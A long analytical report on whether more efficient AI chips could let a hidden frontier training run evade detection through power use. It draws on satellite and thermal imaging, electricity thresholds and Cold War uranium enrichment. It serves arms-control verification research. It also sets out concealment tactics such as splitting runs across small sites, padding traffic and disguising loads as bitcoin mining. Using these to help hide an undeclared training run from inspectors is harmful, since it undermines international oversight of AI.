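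Colossus in Memphis, the second site, was already running. The Federation's analyst identified the main hall, cooling towers, air-cooled chillers, gas turbines and three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third covered about as much ground as the larger one, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW, and the utility's announcements supported this. Epoch's cooling model was less precise here, giving roughly 200 to 500 MW against a published capacity of 300 MW.

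Overhead pictures also showed xAI breaking the rules. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. These turbines were easier to spot, though, because local residents knew where to look and gas turbines are large, with visible exhaust stacks.

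Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips in a data centre, their type and the power they use are all hard to determine from satellite imagery. The Federation agrees that a satellite cannot photograph chips inside a building, but thinks broad estimates of capacity are possible. The results from Colossus support both views. An analyst could tell that the site drew hundreds of megawatts, but 200 MW and 500 MW would allow very different training runs.

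### Pictures of the heat itself

A thermal camera can show whether a chiller seen in a visible-light photograph is working. The camera records infrared radiation, which warm surfaces give off more strongly than cool ones. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. Its images have a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which the Federation calls uniquely high for a thermal satellite and probably enough to show useful details of buildings.

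SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* offers investors a way to tell when a new data centre starts up, as its cooling comes on and its computers begin to draw power. DataCentreNews UK reports that the company can take images by day and night and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. These claims come from a company that sells the images, and it also advertises a service that works "regardless of weather", although clouds block thermal infrared much as they block visible light.

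The main public demonstration of thermal imaging at a computing site is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) describes as one of the largest data centres in the United States. The image shows heat at the cooling systems, substations and other heavily loaded equipment. Because the site is so large, the image is not evidence that the method would work at 10 MW, let alone 1 MW.

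Rough arithmetic suggests where thermal detection would get difficult. One pixel covers about 12 square metres, so a cooling-tower fan like those in Omaha fills about two pixels, while a rooftop air conditioner a couple of metres across fills only part of one and blends into the roof around it. Sunlight can also mask a small site, since at midday it can deliver about 1 kW to each square metre of roof. A 10 MW site in a building of 2,000 square metres releases 5 kW per square metre of floor, which stands out, but a 130 kW load in a building of the same size releases only 0.065 kW per square metre. Night images avoid the sun, and most of the heat leaves through the cooling equipment rather than the roof, so this comparison indicates scale and is not a detection limit.

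Even a perfect thermal camera would not solve the problem that utilities have with their meters, because a supermarket that uses 130 kW of electricity also gives off about 130 kW of heat. An analyst can use a camera without asking the utility, but it helps most when an address is already under suspicion. Police in Sandwell, for example, used a drone to detect the miners' heat at a building they already suspected.

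### The evidence for a 10 MW limit

The public evidence on the smallest data centre that satellites can detect comes largely from one test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

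Four sites is a very small sample. Even if the program could find half of all data centres below 10 MW, it would miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is just the round number at its upper end.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it is based on. A program that finds three quarters of sites on average would get a perfect score on ten sites about one time in 18, but almost never on thirty. The score also leaves out false alarms. A program that labelled every large building a data centre would find all the real ones, but it would also flag warehouses and factories, leaving an agency with thousands of places to check.

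The table compares the site sizes in these studies with the two training runs. The multipliers are arithmetic and apply to the whole facility at peak load.

| Evidence | Size of site | Reference run drops below it at | Larger run drops below it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database, where coverage gets thin | 100 MW | 1.8× | 4.5× |
| Federation of American Scientists, lower end of the sites it focuses on | 50 MW | 3.5× | 9× |
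| Clymer's classifier | 10 MW | 17.5× | 45× |

A tenfold gain would therefore leave the reference run just within the range where the classifier worked, and a hundredfold gain would put it among the sites the classifier missed. If only the chips improved, the run would still peak at 27 MW or more, however efficient they became, and would never drop below 10 MW.

### From cooling towers to ordinary air conditioners

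Koopmanschap and Barten explain why detection might fail at around that size. They ask what still distinguishes a computing site from its neighbours as it shrinks from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100, assuming about 1 kW for each. More efficient hardware would need less power and cooling for the same number of H100-equivalents, so the reference run should be matched to their sites by power. After a hundredfold gain, for example, it would look from above like their site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, while doing the work of 103,000 H100s.

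| Size in their analysis | Power | Cooling equipment | How common it is in the United States | Closest version of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones | 10× (13 MW) |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of commercial buildings, 19% of floor space | 100× (1.3 MW) |
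| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners: 43% of commercial buildings, 58% of floor space | 1,000× (130 kW) |

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely have a cooling tower, and any they have is usually compact and on the roof, so a tall array on the ground beside one looks out of place. Such arrays only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. Suppliers' standard designs for 1 MW data centres use air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes that stand beside hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and needs only two to six cooling units, with condensers like those of a shop's air conditioning.

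The percentages support this argument less well than they seem to. Only 3% of commercial buildings have a central chiller, and 3% of smaller buildings have a cooling tower, so on this measure a chiller is no more ordinary on a small building than a tower. A 10 MW site probably stands out because it has so much cooling for the size of the building. By a common rule of thumb, an ordinary commercial building of 2,000 square metres needs about 190 kW of cooling. By that estimate, a 10 MW site of the same size has more than 50 times as much cooling as an ordinary building needs, a 1.3 MW site has about 7 times as much, and a 130 kW site has less.

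This approach also works for large sites without cooling towers, such as Abilene, which uses air-cooled chillers. At 10 MW such a site would probably need around ten chillers, which is a lot for a small building. At 1.3 MW an analyst might find one or two and would have to decide whether that was too many for the building's supposed purpose. That would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, so Koopmanschap and Barten may be a little too pessimistic about sites of this size.

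The paper acknowledges that its evidence is thin. Its 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open-research analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. The figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment lowers the odds of detection at every size, and the paper does not rule out that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could then stay hidden.

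Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its count to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China in general and 3.36 million to other owners, including some smaller companies it knows of. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips and would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is about ten times as many as the reference run needs on H100s, so the limit would not rule out a secret run of that size, though it would rule out one several times larger than today's biggest sites.

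Combining satellite images with electricity records should help, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the two are independent. If a test based on each wrongly flagged 1% of 210,000 buildings at random, both tests would flag only 21 of the same buildings. In practice the errors would overlap more than that. A cold store's constant refrigeration gives it both a flat electrical load and a lot of cooling equipment, so both tests could flag it. The combination works better for excluding other buildings, such as an office that has large chillers but uses little power at night.

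### People, suppliers and inspections

Researchers who design checks for international AI agreements generally treat satellite images as one source among several. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six include satellites, five power monitoring, five whistleblower protection, and four human intelligence or interviews. The two found that none of the proposals assesses whether these measures still work as the sites shrink.

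In their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring power grids and off-grid generators, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW. They also note that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If the efficiency of whole facilities improved at the same rate, 10 MW would be enough to do the same cluster's work after about five and a half years, or after seven and a half if the yearly factor were 1.4 (own calculation). Grid analysis is therefore most useful in the first years of an agreement.

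Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely more on images and on information from companies and the public. They propose using satellite and aerial pictures, including infrared ones, along with news reports and social media posts that might mention an unexplained construction project. They expect both to work best in combination with inspections of suspect sites. That seems right for the sizes at issue here, because an analyst can only guess from a picture what a 1.3 MW building contains, while an inspector inside can tell within minutes whether it holds servers or cold storage. But inspectors can visit only so many places, and a government has to agree to let them in.

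Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' public statements and private records could also reveal an undeclared site. Sites that use less power also leave less of this evidence. A 130 MW site needs rows of generators and chillers and its own substation, whereas a 130 kW site might need only a single delivery of standard equipment.

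Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and estimate that they could be put in place in less than a year. These sources include spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Smaller sites do need fewer electricians and guards, but more efficient chips would not obviously reduce the number of researchers, engineers and data workers needed to train a frontier model. An engineer would also know as much about a model trained on 130 kW as about one trained on 130 MW.

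The remaining technical methods require access to the site's surroundings or its network. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect vibration from compressors and fans, but someone has to place them near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten class them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Intercepted internet traffic is weak evidence for a site of any size. During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but over cables inside the site. The traffic entering or leaving the site consists mostly of occasional transfers, such as downloads of training data and software updates, and many ordinary businesses produce as much.

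## Uranium enrichment as a precedent

In the 1950s, enriching uranium for nuclear weapons took so much electricity that power consumption could reveal it. The CIA could estimate a Soviet plant's consumption from a magazine photograph. A newer process then cut the electricity needed to about a fiftieth, and for years US intelligence did not detect that the Soviet Union had switched to it.

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a different mass) that splits readily in reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them using the 1.27% difference in their mass. It converts the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and passes it through a long series of separating stages.

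The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much of this sorting a plant does:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, depleted waste and original feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. By this formula, making 25 kg of 90% uranium with 0.3% left in the waste takes about 4,800 SWU. A plant that does 5,000 SWU a year can therefore make enough for roughly one weapon a year, though the amount needed varies by design. As with FLOP, different machines do the same number of SWU for a given job but use different amounts of energy per SWU.

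### Two processes, one fiftieth of the electricity

The older process, gaseous diffusion, pumps the gas through porous membranes, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Each stage has its own compressor and heat exchanger, and a plant needs about 1,400 stages to reach reactor grade. A centrifuge spins the gas at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute, so the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each stage separates the molecules so much better that 30 to 40 stages are enough for weapons grade.

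The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts diffusion at 2,400 to 2,500 kWh per SWU and centrifuges at 40 to 50 kWh. La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity* gives 2,500 kWh for diffusion and 50 kWh for centrifuges. Reference pages often repeat each other, but a real plant supports the diffusion figure. France's Georges Besse plant could produce 10.8 million SWU a year and needed three to four of the 915 MW reactors next door. If those reactors ran all year, the plant used 2,200 to 3,000 kWh per SWU. The centrifuge figure would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion that centrifuges use far less electricity.

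| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per SWU | 2,400 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Energy for 5,000 SWU, about one weapon | 12 GWh | 0.25 GWh |
| Average power over a year | 1.4 MW | 29 kW |
| Average power for 7.5 million SWU a year, the capacity of the French replacement plant | 2,050 MW | 43 MW |

All the power figures are calculated. An ordinary American house connection, at 48 kW, could carry the 29 kW. The 1.4 MW for diffusion is more theoretical, because a diffusion plant needs its long chain of compressors however little it produces, and it would not have been sensible to build one for a single weapon a year. Centrifuges replaced both the compressors and the heat exchangers, so the saving applied to nearly the whole plant. In data-centre terms, it was a whole-facility multiplier of about 48, which would reduce the reference run to 2.7 MW.

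By the 1960s, according to the physicist Scott Kemp, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator (quoted in Milan 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

### Reading a plant from its power lines

In *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, the agency officer Henry Lowenhaupt described how analysts tried to work out how much electricity enrichment plants used when they still relied on diffusion. A plant's output was directly proportional to its electricity use. One group of economists estimated how much electricity a region generated and subtracted what ordinary customers would use. Charles Reeves, who had controlled power flows at the Boston Edison Company, tried to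 trace the lines that fed each site. Managers doubted that either method would work.

In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room of the Urals electricity grid. The room had a wall-sized diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations. The censor had taped over the names and meters.

Reeves eventually recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of how its lines connected. He then worked outwards, matching dots on the wall to British visitors' counts of five generators at one power station and eight at another. He recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Balloon cameras had also photographed the strips cut through the forest for power lines.

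Some of the best evidence came from dull sources, such as a book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals. It described a 102-mile power line from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and ended up at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the Soviets had a diffusion plant.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, or about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. A declassified CIA study estimated the generating capacity in the Urals area at 6,500 MW, so the plant was taking about 15% of it. In July a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and the pictures showed that Reeves's estimate was about 10% too high.

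The same work also showed that smaller loads were harder to interpret. Reeves found that a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura apparently drew up to 100 MW, close to the reference run's load, but he couldn't tell what the site was for. It turned out to be a nuclear weapons factory and store.

### What the power figures missed

By 1965 US intelligence had found every Soviet centre that produced weapons material and knew fairly accurately how much electricity the diffusion plants used. But according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, its estimates of their output remained very uncertain because nobody outside knew how efficient the plants were. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, a plant drawing 1,000 MW would produce about 3.7 million SWU a year, enough to make material for some 700 weapons. A plant that used half as much electricity per SWU would produce twice as much from the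 same power.

The uncertainty was worse than the analysts realised. The Soviet Union had started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 at Novouralsk, which the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk, so the plant was already running when Reeves began to puzzle over the photograph. The first phase of a much larger centrifuge complex opened there by 1962, and the whole complex was working by 1964. In a July 1964 estimate, US intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because of the size of the Soviet diffusion plants.

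An accurate power figure could still lead to a large underestimate of enrichment. If 2% of a 1,000 MW supply went to centrifuges that used 50 kWh per SWU, they would do as much separative work as diffusion did with the other 98%. Early centrifuges may have been less efficient, but a share of 2% or even 10% would have fallen within Reeves's 15% margin of error. An inspector who assumes today's 2.2 pJ per FLOP at a site with far better chips would similarly underestimate how much computation it can do.

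US officials had a warning, because Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, came to the University of Virginia after his release in 1956 and repeated his work there. When he patented the design in the West, Soviet officials recognised it but decided not to protest, so that foreigners would keep thinking the Soviet Union relied on diffusion. According to the chief Soviet centrifuge designer of the 1950s, the country kept its industrial centrifuge plants secret for more than 30 years.

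### Searching for a small plant

In Physics Today (2008), the centrifuge specialists Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp explained why a small centrifuge plant is so hard to find from a distance. A typical plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, about as much as an average food-service building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. They concluded that infrared cameras can't distinguish a centrifuge plant from other buildings. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so leaks draw air in and little uranium gets out. What does escape is undetectable more than a few kilometres away, so a searcher would already need to know roughly where the plant is.

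A secret plant could also start from reactor-grade uranium, which takes much less work to enrich to weapons grade than natural uranium does. With about 2,000 older centrifuges, it could produce 90 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year in a building of 500 square metres. At 160 watts per square metre, the building would draw about 80 kW.

If hardware became 100 times more efficient, the reference run, housed in a building of 2,000 square metres, would still use about four times as much power per square metre as a centrifuge plant. With a thousandfold gain, it would use less power per square metre than the plant.

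Lasers may make enrichment even harder to detect. Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016) reports a calculation that a laser plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year could fit its separation units into 300 square metres and use less energy than almost any centrifuge plant. The calculation depends on assumptions about a process that no company yet runs commercially.

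### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, named a site near Natanz at a press conference in August 2002. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, disputes the popular account that the group discovered the site. He cites a trade journalist's report that US analysts had suspected it for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. They had given its coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, before the press conference. Lewis thinks a source inside the smuggling network that supplied Iran also helped. His account is a plausible reconstruction, but much of the record was still classified when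 he wrote it.

The group also misidentified the site as a nuclear fuel factory. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, examined a commercial satellite image and other sources and judged that it was most likely a centrifuge plant. The builders had dug two enormous pits for underground halls. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003) repeats the opposition group's claim that Iran had disguised the work as an anti-desertification project.

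Electricity use would have been a poor clue even at a plant as large as Natanz, where Iran planned about 54,000 centrifuges to supply fuel for a power reactor. A typical 1,000 MW reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year. At 50 kWh per SWU, enrichment would draw an average of 0.8 MW, a little less than an average American hospital. Iran's older machines may have needed more.

Once inspectors were watching Natanz, the obvious way for Iran to keep open the option of making a weapon was to build a second secret plant. American, British and French intelligence looked for one and found it at Fordow, near Qom. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials called the site "very heavily disguised" and said they had watched its construction for several years, but did not explain how they had first found it. The plant was to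 hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a reactor but enough for perhaps one or two weapons a year.

After the Fordow site was found, analysts did not have enough evidence to be highly confident that it was an enrichment plant until 2009, according to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*. Neither Natanz nor Fordow was operating when it became public, so there was no enrichment load to measure. Analysts could photograph excavation and construction, which would not have been possible for a plant installed in an existing 500-square-metre building. These two successes are therefore weak evidence of how often such a search would fail.

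### Evidence that does not depend on power

Analysts now rely more on what a centrifuge programme has to buy. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges* lists special metals, magnets, bearings and precision machine tools. Analysts can trace these purchases before a plant exists, but they can't measure its electricity use until it starts running.

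A secret plant also needs uranium. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6* (Kemp, 2008) proposed looking for the chemical plants that make uranium hexafluoride, because they release particles that air samples might pick up. The Physics Today article recommended that inspectors also track the hexafluoride from the moment a declared plant makes it. Staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission were already recommending controls on the uranium trade in 1960, according to documents at the National Security Archive.

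Inspectors can collect evidence that isn't available from outside. At Natanz, the IAEA found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. It also learned of enrichment experiments that Iran had failed to declare.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), however, argues that nearly any country could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or restricted materials, which would leave few suspicious purchases to trace. It concludes that governments may instead have to address why countries want weapons.

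### Where the comparison fails

The first difference is that a bomb needs about as much separative work as it did in 1960, while the largest training runs grow fivefold each year. A more efficient enrichment process therefore permanently cut the power needed for each weapon, but growth in training runs would cancel a 48-fold efficiency gain in 2.4 years. The precedent fits a developer who wants to reach a fixed level of capability in secret better than it fits a race for the largest model.

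Training also leaves nothing like the particles that inspectors found at Natanz. The chips look the same afterwards. The trained model is a file that an operator can copy off the site and then delete from the machines, along with the records of the run. There is also no equivalent of the uranium supply, since training data can be copied without leaving less of it anywhere.

Uranium enrichment and AI computing both have peaceful uses that can hide military ones. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can start enriching uranium to weapons grade within days, and a data centre that runs AI models for users can switch its chips to training. Inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is at a declared plant, but at a data centre they would need to know what the chips are calculating, which an operator has both commercial and military reasons to keep private.

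Purchases helped to expose the enrichment plant at Natanz, and they should be even better evidence of a secret training run, at least while the most efficient hardware still comes from a few suppliers. A country that could build its own centrifuges would find it much harder to build its own equivalent of an H100.

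## Does higher efficiency end detection by power?

Centrifuges cut the electricity needed to enrich uranium by a factor of 50, so analysts had to find enrichment plants by means other than their power use. More efficient AI hardware would similarly hide a training run if the developer ran it at a site used for nothing else. It would do less to hide the leading developers, who use gigawatts for experiments and for serving users, and who have so far put their efficiency gains toward more computing.

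### Where each run drops below the thresholds

The reference run peaks at 175 MW. Dividing that by the power level an observer might notice gives the efficiency gain needed to bring its peak below that level. The larger run, the outside estimate for a 2026 model, peaks 2.6 times higher and so needs 2.6 times the gain.

| Level | What happens there | Reference run | Larger run | Reference run if only the chips improve |
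|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | Texas law applies | 2.3× | 6× | 175× or never |
| 50 MW | FERC's definition of a large load applies | 3.5× | 9× | Never |
| 20 MW | US Energy Department's proposed threshold, which FERC did not adopt | 9× | 23× | Never |
| 10 MW | The public satellite test stops finding sites | 17.5× | 45× | Never |
| 500 kW of computing equipment | EU reporting duty applies | 290× | 760× | Never |
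| 100 kW | The site looks like a shop | 1,750× | 4,500× | Never |

In the last column, the AI chips improve while the other computing equipment draws as much power as it does today. The peak then levels off at 74 or 89 MW, depending on the server figures used. The lower figure is just under the Texas threshold, and the higher one is above it. If fans and processors also slowed down, the peak could level off as low as 27 MW, which is below FERC's threshold but above all the lower ones.

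Some of these levels have a firmer basis than others. FERC's figure is a starting point, and each grid operator may propose a different definition if it can justify it, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The 10 MW level comes from a single test with few small sites, and no rule sets a threshold at 100 kW.

At their current pace of improvement, chips would take eight or nine years to become 17.5 times more efficient. A developer who only wanted to match Grok 4 could cut power by the same factor in about two years, if better algorithms keep reducing the necessary computation threefold a year.

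### The argument in three premises

The case that efficiency will end detection by power goes like this:

1. If hardware becomes N times more efficient, a training run draws 1/N of the power.
2. Observers notice a site only if it draws more than a certain amount.
3. Nothing except its power reveals the site.

So if N is large enough, the run goes unnoticed.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Without the third, observers still couldn't detect the run by its power use, but they could find it another way. The argument also rests on the unstated assumptions that the run occupies one site and that the developer uses the site for nothing else.

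Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar argument about the amount of computing a violation requires. They call the amount at which a check stops working its enforcement breaking point. They expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before the other two tasks of an AI agreement, tracking newly made chips and monitoring known sites.

### Does power fall to 1/N?

Power falls to 1/N only if the whole facility improves, and only if the developer doesn't use the gain to train a larger model. With a larger model,

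peak power = 175 MW × growth in compute / N

A developer who does ten times as much computing on hardware that is ten times as efficient still draws 175 MW.

Leading developers have gone further than that, and the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky. Larger models also attract customers, and ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. Electricity costs little compared with hardware, so a company has more to gain from using all its existing power to run better chips than from shrinking its sites.

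Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible training run of 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's total, that would draw about 10 GW on 2025 hardware. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut that to about 1 GW, and it would take a thousandfold gain to reduce it to about 10 MW.

But this objection applies to companies competing for the best model. A government that wanted a secret equivalent of Grok 4 could stop at that size and use the whole efficiency gain to reduce power. Its power demand would fall to 1/N, provided the processors, memory and networking improved along with the chips.

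### Do observers notice only large loads?

The cryptocurrency mine in Sandwell drew 150 to 300 kW, far below every American threshold, but police noticed it because it was out of place in a small industrial unit. A developer who chose a more suitable building would not stand out in this way.

Regulators can also change the legal thresholds. If they lowered the American one from 50 MW to 1 MW, the reference run would need a 175-fold efficiency gain to get under it, instead of a 3.5-fold gain. But the list of sites above the threshold would be much longer, since about 22,000 American commercial buildings average around 1.3 MW, and most of them have nothing to do with computing.

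A load above the thresholds can be noticed without being identified as AI training. After a tenfold gain, the local utility would still notice the reference run, but the operator could pass it off as a bitcoin mine. Detection by power could therefore fail at a smaller gain than the table suggests if the aim is to identify AI training, not just to find large electricity users.

### Splitting the run among several sites

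A developer can also lower the power at each site by splitting the run across several sites. This reduction multiplies with the one from efficiency, so with ten sites and hardware ten times as efficient, each site draws a hundredth of the original power. The table gives the average power per site, before any losses from splitting.

| Number of sites | Today's hardware | 10× more efficient | 100× more efficient |
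|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 MW | 13 MW | 1.3 MW |
| 10 | 13 MW | 1.3 MW | 130 kW |
| 100 | 1.3 MW | 130 kW | 13 kW |

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a training run that one company coordinated across many locations. The paper distinguishes this from training on computers contributed by many independent parties, as with Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 model.

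Epoch AI examined whether one company could spread a 10 GW training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to gas power plants with spare capacity. Each site would hold a full copy of the model and process a share of the training data. After every batch, the sites would combine their results and apply the same update to every copy.

The difficulty is how long this exchange takes. Epoch imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds in a 100-day run. To avoid slowing training by more than 5%, the sites would have to finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fibre linking the sites, so most of the exchange would be spent transmitting the data. At 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the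 capacity of a major transatlantic cable, the exchange would take about 220 milliseconds.

A link that fast would need about 120 pairs of fibres. Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and that the run would take at most five days longer. In 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

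Epoch designed this network to find enough power, not to hide its use. Each of the 23 sites would have 300 to 800 MW, more than the whole reference run would draw. Companies would still prefer a single campus, because long links between sites add points of failure and engineering work. Epoch expects developers to split runs mainly when they need more than about 10 GW.

A smaller run would be much easier to split. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates. Over 100 days, that is one update every 37 seconds, so allowing a 5% delay leaves 1.8 seconds for each exchange. At 16 bits per parameter, each link would need about 6,000 gigabits per second, roughly a ninth of what one pair of fibres carries in Epoch's design (arithmetic). Grok 4 took over 100 times as much compute as V3, so a run of that size would probably need more than one pair, but far fewer than 120.

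#### Training over the internet

Ordinary internet connections are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging one update of V3 would take about eight days. The whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers get around this by exchanging updates less often. In the DiLoCo method, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the participants combine their copies, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. The computers training INTELLECT-1 worked alone for about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Other methods shrink the updates by using fewer bits or sending only the most important changes.

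The loss grows with the number of participants. Using eight participants instead of one is equivalent to using 1.5 times less compute, and Epoch estimates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single site for the same result. By the same rule, ten sites would need nearly 1.6 times as much. With hardware ten times as efficient, each site would draw about 2 MW instead of 1.3 MW. Slow links would therefore increase the compute and power needed for a hidden run, but they wouldn't make hiding it impossible.

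The largest models trained over the internet have used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Their training compute is growing 20-fold a year, and at that rate would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. The largest volunteer project so far, the protein-simulation network Folding@home, could have done about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak, or 4% of Grok 4's total.

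A government with its own chips would not have that problem, because it would only have to connect buildings it already controls, and it could lay fibre between them.

#### Many small sites against one large one

More sites also give observers more chances. Suppose an intelligence service has a 50% chance of finding a single large site. If a developer splits the run across ten smaller sites and the chances are independent, the service needs only a 6.7% chance of finding each one to have a 50% chance of finding at least one. Splitting therefore helps the developer only if the chance of finding each small site is below 6.7%. That may well be true of 1.3 MW sites, since the only public satellite test missed all four of its sites below 10 MW.

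Unlike a single-site run, a split run would send large bursts of data out of each site at regular intervals, which could reveal it. Encryption would conceal the content of the data but not its volume or timing. However, an investigator would need access to the cable, and a developer who owned the fibre could hide the bursts by sending meaningless data between them.

### The rest of a developer's computing

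A leading developer's final training run uses only a small part of its compute. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The reference run's peak power would be about 9% of the 2025 capacity. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve users and the other half for research and development.

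Final runs also use a minority of the research half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of their final runs. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, training data generation and unreleased models. If half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW went to research and 9.6% of that to final runs, the final runs would average about 90 MW over the year. This figure is rough because it mixes data from two years and treats a share of spending as a share of power.

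Epoch has estimated the computing capacity of five developers at the end of 2025. The table converts these estimates to power at OpenAI's ratio of about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent, then divides the results by 100. Only OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, so the other developers' power figures are calculated from that ratio.

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Approximate power | After a 100× gain, with no growth |
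|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | 1.9 GW | 19 MW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | 1.7 GW | 17 MW |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | 1.3 GW | 13 MW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | 1.1 GW | 11 MW |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 (0.6–0.7) | 0.7 GW | 7 MW |

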